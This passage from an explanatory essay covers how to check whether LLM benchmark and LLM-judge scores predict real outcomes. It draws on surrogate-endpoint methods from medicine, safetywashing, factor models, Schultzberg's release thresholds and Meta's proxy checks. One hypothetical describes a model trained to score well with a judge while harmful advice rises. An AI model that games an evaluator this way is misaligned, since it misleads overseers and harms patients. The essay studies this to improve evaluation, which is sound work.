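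The main patterns don't depend on outdated models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of nine results held in both groups. The ninth went in the same direction, but with half as many models it was no longer statistically significant. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, compared with 0.21 among the older ones).

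### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress in safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

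Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other safety benchmarks, though the average difference was only 0.04. The relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. This makes sense for WMDP, because a more capable model can correctly answer more questions about weapons.

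A safety score that rises with capability can still be accurate. A model that knows more pharmacology probably makes fewer mistakes with methotrexate, and patients benefit whether the improvement is called safety or capability. However, the score may add nothing to what the hospital already knows from other tests.

It can check this with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how two measures relate among systems of equal capability:

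partial correlation = (r_ST − r_SC × r_TC) ÷ √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_TC²))

Suppose the safety score (S) correlates at 0.5 with the share of safe replies in actual use (T). If general capability (C) correlates at 0.8 with the safety score and at 0.6 with safe replies, the partial correlation between the score and safe replies, controlling for capability, is 0.02 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.04. The safety score would therefore hardly help the hospital choose among equally capable systems. The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well capability is measured.

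### Separating ability from size and noise

A partial correlation removes the influence of one known quantity. Researchers can go further and estimate abilities that nobody observes directly, which statisticians call *latent variables*. The simplest model of this kind comes from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

Desai and colleagues tested whether predicting a language model's answers on two benchmarks requires a separate ability for each. Their formula gives the model a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. They estimated abilities from 80% of the answers and predicted the rest, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities raised the score by only 0.011 for knowledge and reasoning, but by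 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, fitted a more elaborate model to scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested openly available models. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of who holds what after a series of swaps. The thesis starts from a standard factor model, in which each score is a weighted sum of a few abilities plus an error:

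score on a task = (loading₁ × ability₁) + (loading₂ × ability₂) + … + error

A factor model separates a language model's ability from a benchmark's own noise. It uses *loadings*, which are the weights that a task gives to each ability. Suppose a task depends on one ability with a loading of 0.8, and a language model is 1.5 units above average in that ability. The language model should then score 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units above average on the task. If it scores only 0.9 units above average, the factor model treats the missing 0.3 as error, which includes anything peculiar to that task, such as confusing instructions.

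Larger language models tend to do better at everything, so an "ability" found by a factor model may be little more than a measure of size. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores across 591 models, and named it Artificial General Ability. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model to the puzzle scores, one factor again accounted for most of the variation that the tasks shared (72%). This factor was also related to the models' number of parameters, the usual measure of size.

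Kearns therefore made size an input:

ability = (weight × logarithm of the number of parameters) + remainder

The weight measures how quickly an ability grows with model size. The remainder is the part of the ability that size does not explain, so a small model that detects sarcasm unusually well for its size gets a positive remainder on the relevant ability.

The thesis also adjusts the scores for guessing and for the 100% maximum. This matters because the tasks offered between 2 and 19 options. A model that scores 60% with two options covers a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, while one that scores 60% with six options covers just over half.

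With both changes, three large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Based on the tasks with the highest loadings, Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and common sense, and the third as keeping track of many steps. The third appeared mainly in the largest models.

Accounting for size may not have produced this separation. When Kearns adjusted the scores but left size out, the factors were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the separation seems to come mostly from the adjustment. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but size still accounted for between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three abilities.

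Size also can't fully explain the general factor in the earlier research. Size accounted for 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor and 47% in Kearns's. The rest could come from better training data or methods, which may well improve many abilities at once. Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is illusory therefore seems too strong.

To test whether the estimated abilities were useful, Kearns left out one task at a time and used the abilities to predict the top fifth of scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that does not account for noise in each task. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the advantage came from one task. The method is promising, but the evidence that it predicts better is weak.

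Even a successful latent-variable model cannot easily separate ability from errors that tests share, because it counts whatever several tasks have in common as ability and whatever is peculiar to one task as noise. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so skill at eliminating bad options could be counted as part of an ability. Including tasks in other formats would help, for the same reason that a multitrait-multimethod matrix needs more than one method. The data also contained no safety tests or results from actual use.

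### When a developer raises the score

Suppose the hospital does all of this and gets an encouraging answer. Across 20 unrelated systems, each extra 10 points on the licensing exam goes with four fewer harmful replies per 1,000, and the relationship holds among systems of similar size. A vendor then announces that its new version scores 10 points higher. The effect on patients depends on how the vendor did it:

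- If it trained the model on more and better medical text, the model may know more medicine and make about four fewer harmful replies per 1,000.
- If it trained the model on old exam questions, the model may have learned how examiners write, with no effect on its replies to patients.
- If it trained the model always to choose an answer, the score may rise because guesses are sometimes right, while patients get more guesses when a scan or a blood test is missing.

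The data from the 20 systems are the same in all three cases. They describe how scores and harm varied across existing models, which developers had built mostly by improving many things at once. They don't show what happens when someone raises the score by a particular method. Kearns makes the same point about latent-variable models, which are observational and can't show that an ability causes a score.

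*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that even a well-designed benchmark cannot settle some of the assumptions behind its use, including how closely a proxy outcome resembles the real one. On this view, if the proxy is a poor match for the real outcome, a developer will not improve care by raising the score. The paper still treats benchmarks as a necessary starting point.

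A weak correlation across existing models can also mislead, by hiding the value of the skill being measured. Suppose half of the models in the MedQA comparison had high scores because their developers had trained them for the exam. The correlation between exam scores and performance on real cases could then be close to zero, even if teaching a model more medicine would improve both. A hospital would be wrong to dismiss medical knowledge on this evidence.

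Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing a model in a known way and measuring both the score and the outcome before and after the change. Each comparison covers only one kind of change, so evidence of trial-level surrogacy requires many comparisons.

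## Checking whether gains in a metric produce gains in outcomes

Medical researchers have compared changes in proxies with changes in outcomes for decades, because many drug trials use a *surrogate endpoint*, something quicker to measure than death or disability. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists blood pressure in cardiovascular disease and eye pressure in glaucoma as well-established surrogates. Others seemed just as sensible, but researchers found them unreliable when they counted deaths.

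### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this worked. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reports that the researchers randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the proxy, extra heartbeats, had already improved in everyone who might receive the drugs.

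NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). About two thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should stop using treatments designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias.

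Extra heartbeats do predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the risk. Fleming and DeMets explained in 1996 that a proxy may be a sign of a disease without causing the harm, and that a treatment may affect patients in ways the proxy doesn't capture. Baker and Kramer showed in 2003 that this can happen even when the proxy and the outcome are perfectly correlated within each group of patients.

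Suppose a patient's yearly risk of death without a drug is 2%, plus 0.1 percentage points for each extra heartbeat per hour. With the drug, the risk starts at 8% and rises at the same rate. Within each group, the number of extra heartbeats predicts risk perfectly. The drug cuts the average from 20 extra heartbeats an hour to 2, but the average risk rises from 4% to 8.2%.

Researchers continued to rely on unproven surrogates after CAST. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

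### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Most importantly, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve their prediction of the outcome. The number of extra heartbeats fails this test for encainide, because a patient on the drug had a higher risk than an untreated patient with the same number.

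Suppose the imaginary hospital uses an LLM judge to score drafted replies. The score meets Prentice's criterion if two drafts with the same score are equally likely to lead to harm, whichever version of the drafting model wrote them. A new version that sounds more confident could break this condition, because clinicians might check its drafts less carefully and so miss more mistakes than they did in old drafts with the same score.

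*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the criterion holds only if the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome and no effect through anything the researchers did not measure. Measuring several relevant things makes it more plausible that the criterion holds, but does not guarantee it. For example, the hospital could measure editing time as well as the judge's score, to capture some of the change in how clinicians behave.

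The criterion is also hard to confirm. A small study may find no remaining effect of the treatment only because it has too few patients. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that researchers cannot test the criterion at all without outcomes for the people who received the treatment. They consider the criterion more plausible where AI only automates an accepted measurement, such as a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. By the same reasoning, a software check of a drafted dose against the physician's order is a safer surrogate than a judge's overall impression of quality.

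### From patients to trials

Researchers can also ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more tend to improve the outcome more. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues set out a way to answer this by comparing many trials. *Individual-level* association describes whether patients with better surrogate values do better. *Trial-level* association describes whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome:

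effect on outcome = intercept + slope × effect on surrogate + error

The slope is the expected change in the outcome for each extra unit of change in the surrogate. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually pass at the individual level but less often at the trial level. It gives three possible causes: the treatment affects the outcome directly, other factors affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or doctors change a patient's care in response to the surrogate.

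Suppose the hospital and nine others share a drafting tool and together send 10,000 drafted replies a day. Before each of six releases, an LLM judge scored the new version's drafts for a fixed set of old messages. The hospitals then ran a 16-day live test, randomly assigning half of the incoming messages to the new version and half to the version already in use. They counted the replies that patients or clinicians reported as containing harmful advice, which were between 10 and 20 of every 1,000.

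| Release | Gain in judge score (0–100 scale) | Fall in harmful-advice reports per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | 0.0 |
| D | 7 | 4.0 |
| E | 1 | −0.5 |
| F | 4 | 2.5 |

A negative number in the last column means that reports rose. The average gain is 3 points and the average fall is 1.5 reports. To find the slope, the hospitals multiply each release's distance from the average gain by its distance from the average fall. They add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared distances from the average gain:

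slope = 21 ÷ 42 = 0.5

Each extra point from the judge therefore goes with half a report fewer per 1,000 replies. The intercept is zero here, so a gain of 4 points predicts 2 fewer reports. The squared errors of the line's predictions add up to 3.0, and the squared distances from the average fall add up to 13.5:

R-squared = 1 − 3.0 ÷ 13.5 = 0.78

The R-squared of 0.78 is high but uncertain, because it is based on only six releases. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.97, and the interval for the slope runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Estimates from large collections of trials can still be uncertain. *Combining Correlated Outcomes and Surrogate Endpoints in a Network Meta-Analysis* includes 49 studies of colorectal cancer treatments. It estimates a slope of 0.79 between the treatments' effect on how long patients live without the cancer getting worse and their effect on survival,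 with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.09.

### How large a gain is enough

In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical summary, the *surrogate threshold effect*. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts an effect on the outcome different from zero, after allowing for uncertainty. The hospitals can find it by looking for the point where the lower end of the 95% prediction interval reaches zero:

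0.5 × gain − 2.78 × 0.87 × √(1 + 1/6 + (gain − 3)² ÷ 42) = 0

The 0.87 is the typical distance of a release from the line, and 2.78 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with only six releases. The solution is a gain of about 5.5 points. A release that gains 4 points should reduce reports by 2 per 1,000, but the interval runs from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 4.6. The hospitals should therefore still run a live test. For a gain of 7 points, the interval runs from 0.5 to 6.5 fewer reports per 1,000.

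Only one of the six past releases gained more than 5.5 points. If a very large number of releases had the same slope and scatter, the threshold would fall to about 3.4 points, and the hospitals could rely on the judge more often.

### One new kind of release

Releases A to F used the same model with different instructions. For release G, the vendor supplies a new model that it has trained to score well with this judge. G gains 9 points, well above the threshold. The line predicts 4.5 fewer reports per 1,000 replies, but in the live test reports rise by 3 per 1,000.

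This is a *surrogate paradox*, which Chen, Geng and Jia described in 2007. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* explains that it occurs when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. The paper uses the drugs for irregular heartbeats as an example.

The new model could have produced the paradox in several ways:

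- It writes more reassuring drafts, and clinicians check them less carefully.
- It raises scores without improving the patients' records, although good records used to account for both high scores and few reports. This would be a case of causal Goodhart.
- It improves routine replies but worsens urgent ones. If 90 of every 100 drafts gain 11 points and the 10 urgent ones lose 9, the average still rises by 9 points, although most of the potential harm is in the urgent drafts.

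If the hospitals add G to the other six releases, the slope changes from 0.5 to −0.03 and R-squared falls from 0.78 to nearly zero. The judge's scores may still predict the effect of changing the instructions, but six changes of instructions give the hospitals no basis for predicting the effect of a new model.

Cancer researchers face the same question when a new type of drug appears. The statistical models in *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* allow the relationship between surrogate and outcome to differ for each pair of treatments. Sometimes the relationship is stable. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* found that the link between delaying the cancer's progression and prolonging survival was similar in patients with and without mutations in the KRAS gene. The hospitals would need several releases of each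 kind to know whether the link between scores and reports is also stable.

### A rule for releasing without a live test

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to language-model products. He asks when a team can release a change based on an offline test, without running an A/B test (a live comparison like the hospitals'). He works at Spotify, but the data do not come from its products.

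As with unreliable ratings, noise makes the relationship between a metric and an outcome look weaker than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with a customer-support assistant and a log of 200 past changes. An offline judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The live outcome is whether the problem is resolved without the customer needing a human or coming back within seven days. The true R-squared is 0.6, but with the amount of noise he assumes, the uncorrected estimate is 0.24.

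Schultzberg's estimator subtracts the known noise from the variation in the results. In the six-release example, falls in reports have a variance of 2.7, about 0.4 of which comes from chance in the live tests. If we ignore noise in the judge's score, the correction raises R-squared from 0.78 to 0.91. But the correction is unstable with so few releases. If each version had written only 31,000 replies per test instead of 80,000, the same results would give an impossible R-squared of 1.24. Schultzberg's method would adjust this to 1, making the judge look perfect.

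He derives two thresholds from the corrected relationship. A team releases changes that score above the upper threshold, drops those that score below the lower one, and runs a live test on those in between. The thresholds limit the chance that a released change has no benefit or does harm, and the chance that a dropped change would have helped. The table gives the results for the support assistant with both risks limited to 10%.

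| True R-squared | Gain needed for release (percentage points) | Released without a live test | Dropped | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R-squared of 0.9, more than half of the changes need a live test. The rule also limits how often a release goes wrong, but not how much damage results. A hospital would need a stricter rule if a bad release could injure patients.

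These thresholds are valid only if the team knows the true relationship, which in practice it has to estimate from past experiments. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs of past experiments for each log size, with an R-squared of 0.6 and a 5% limit on bad releases. The average rate of bad releases stayed below the limit, at 3.3% with 100 past experiments and 2.7% with 400. But 20% of the logs with 100 experiments produced a rule that broke the limit, compared with 13% with 200 and 6% with 400. A team therefore needs hundreds of comparable experiments to be reasonably sure that its own rule will stay within the limit.

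Mixing different kinds of change to enlarge the log is risky because the experiments need to be comparable. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score does not predict outcomes. When combined, they have an R-squared of 0.81 because one group has higher scores and better outcomes on average. A team should define its groups before it looks at the results. A log can also mislead if it contains only changes that passed an earlier test, as many companies' logs probably do.

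LLM judges can add a bias that larger samples don't remove. Suppose 63% of the old version's drafts and 65% of the new version's are good. A judge correctly labels 95% of bad drafts from either version and 90% of the old version's good drafts, but only 87% of the new version's good drafts because of their style. The measured share of good drafts then falls by 0.25 percentage points, although the true share rose by 2. People have to score drafts from both versions to detect this.

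Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 past live tests of headlines from the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected R-squared was 0.023. The threshold for release was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so under the rule, every headline needed a live test.

This was the right decision, but an easy one, because an informative headline does not necessarily attract clicks. This result does not show how well the rule would work with a judge whose ratings do predict outcomes. The rest of the evidence is simulated, and Schultzberg did not test the rule on releases of a live language-model product.

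### Four levels of validation at Meta

Evidence from live products comes from Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, who describe a software package that Meta uses to check proxies. It divides the work into four levels:

- *Representativity* is whether the cases with known outcomes resemble all the cases.
- The *unit* level is whether the proxy matches the outcome case by case.
- The *estimate* level is whether the proxy gives the same overall answer as the outcome within one experiment or population.
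- The *domain* level is whether the relationship holds across many experiments, periods or places. This level includes trial-level surrogacy.

If a check fails, the package recommends a correction for that failure, or none if no correction would work. Darmon and colleagues describe six uses at Meta. The proxy passed in four of them, once after a correction, and every candidate failed in the other two. The researchers altered the published figures to protect confidential data but say the relative sizes and the conclusions are unchanged.

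One of the successful proxies predicts whether customers will fail to pay, which otherwise takes more than 60 days to find out. It predicted the exact amounts for individual cases poorly, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimated effects had an R-squared of 0.82 and a slope of 0.98 with the real ones. A proxy can therefore be useful for judging experiments even if its individual predictions are too noisy to rely on.

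The proxy agreed with the real outcome about the direction of the effect in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Its predictions of the size of an effect were often far off. Meta uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps, and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise figure. Getting the direction wrong in about one in seven comparisons may be acceptable for payments, but it would be a high error rate for a medical tool.

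The rejected proxies were meant to measure how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue of suspicious ones, and 31.9% of the labelled accounts were scams. After Darmon and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, their best estimate of the scam rate was 3.0%. With the same weights, the three candidate proxies, two of which were language models, detected only 17% to 32% of scams. They had looked better on the unweighted sample because it contained many obvious cases.

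A hospital could make the same mistake by testing its judge only on drafts that clinicians reported. Those drafts contain the errors people notice, and the judge might miss the errors they don't.

This is stronger evidence that such checks can change decisions than a simulation would be. However, the authors work at Meta, and they report how widely teams use the approved proxies but not how often the resulting decisions were right. None of the six cases concerns the quality of a language model's advice.

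### Objections and remedies

Few hospitals will ever have hundreds of comparable releases. Darmon and colleagues consider the domain-level checks unreliable with fewer than five experiments. They consider basic estimates usually stable with ten or more, but recommend an extra allowance for uncertainty with up to about 30. Hospitals that use the same tool can pool their releases, as in the six-release example. Until they have enough releases, they can use the judge to reject bad versions early and test the rest live.

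A surrogate can also correlate well with outcomes across trials by coincidence. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, found that even an invalid surrogate can correlate significantly with deaths across trials. Something similar could happen if a vendor's larger updates both polished the drafts and fixed dangerous errors, so the live tests should include some updates that do only one of these.

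Rare harms are harder to detect because even a single live test may be too small. Suppose a release doubles the rate of severe injury from one in 10,000 replies to two. The hospitals would need about 235,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That would take the ten hospitals 47 days, but one hospital sending 1,000 replies a day would need more than 15 months.

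A *staged release* limits the damage in the meantime. The hospitals could use the new version for 1% of messages for a week, then 10% for two weeks, then all of them. The first stage covers 700 replies. Someone who checks them will almost certainly find a dangerous fault that affects one reply in 100, but there is only a 7% chance that the replies include a fault that affects one in 10,000. The second stage covers 14,000 replies and has about a 75% chance of including such a fault. Rare faults can still get through, but they reach fewer patients before the hospitals have a chance to find them.

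Harmful-advice reports are also a proxy, because people report only the mistakes they notice. A release that makes drafts more convincing could raise the judge's score and reduce reports without making patients safer. An *outcome audit* avoids this problem. The hospitals would choose replies at random, including ones nobody complained about, then check the patients' records and call the patients a month later.

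Audits are expensive, but the judge can make them more informative. Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of 100,000 replies as harmful. In a random sample of 2,000, auditors find harm in 1.8%, while the judge flags 1.3%. The judge's rate is 0.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 1.2% + 0.5%, or 1.7%. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) develops a version of this method that uses the audited cases to set how much weight the predictions get. With large samples, it is at least as precise as using the audited cases alone.

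The sample has to be random. When Darmon and colleagues applied the basic form of this correction to the unrepresentative sample in the scam case, it gave 10.7% for one proxy, more than three times their best estimate.

The hospitals should audit some releases as well as some replies, because once they release high-scoring versions without live tests, they stop collecting evidence about those versions. Schultzberg simulated a team whose changes began to raise scores without helping users. Without audits, 31% of its releases were bad, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Running live tests on a random 40% of the releases that would otherwise have skipped them detected it in 96%.

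That simulated team considered 150 changes in each period and typically took three and a half periods, or roughly 27 audited releases, to notice the problem. A hospital with a few releases a year can't wait for that many, so it should run a live test on every major release.

Some outcomes occur too late for any of these tests. If a reply wrongly reassures a patient with an early symptom of cancer, the harm may not appear for a year. The hospitals can base their decision on an earlier outcome, such as whether a patient who needed an urgent appointment got one, while they keep following the patients. They would then have to check the earlier outcome against the later one, as Meta did with its payment predictions.

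By then the model will probably be obsolete, which was also a problem for the trial of AI Consult in Kenya. Trial-level surrogacy partly addresses this problem because the relationship between score gains and outcome gains may outlast any one model. But it assumes that the next change comes from the same population as past changes. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper, and Release G violated it.

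The hospitals should therefore revalidate the relationship between scores and outcomes at fixed intervals, and whenever they change the judge, adopt a new kind of model or see a score gain outside the range of past releases. A change of judge is the easiest of these to handle if the hospitals have kept the drafts from releases A to F. The new judge can score those drafts in a few hours, and the hospitals can compare its scores with the outcomes they have already collected. If they have kept only the old scores, they will have to start again with new live tests.
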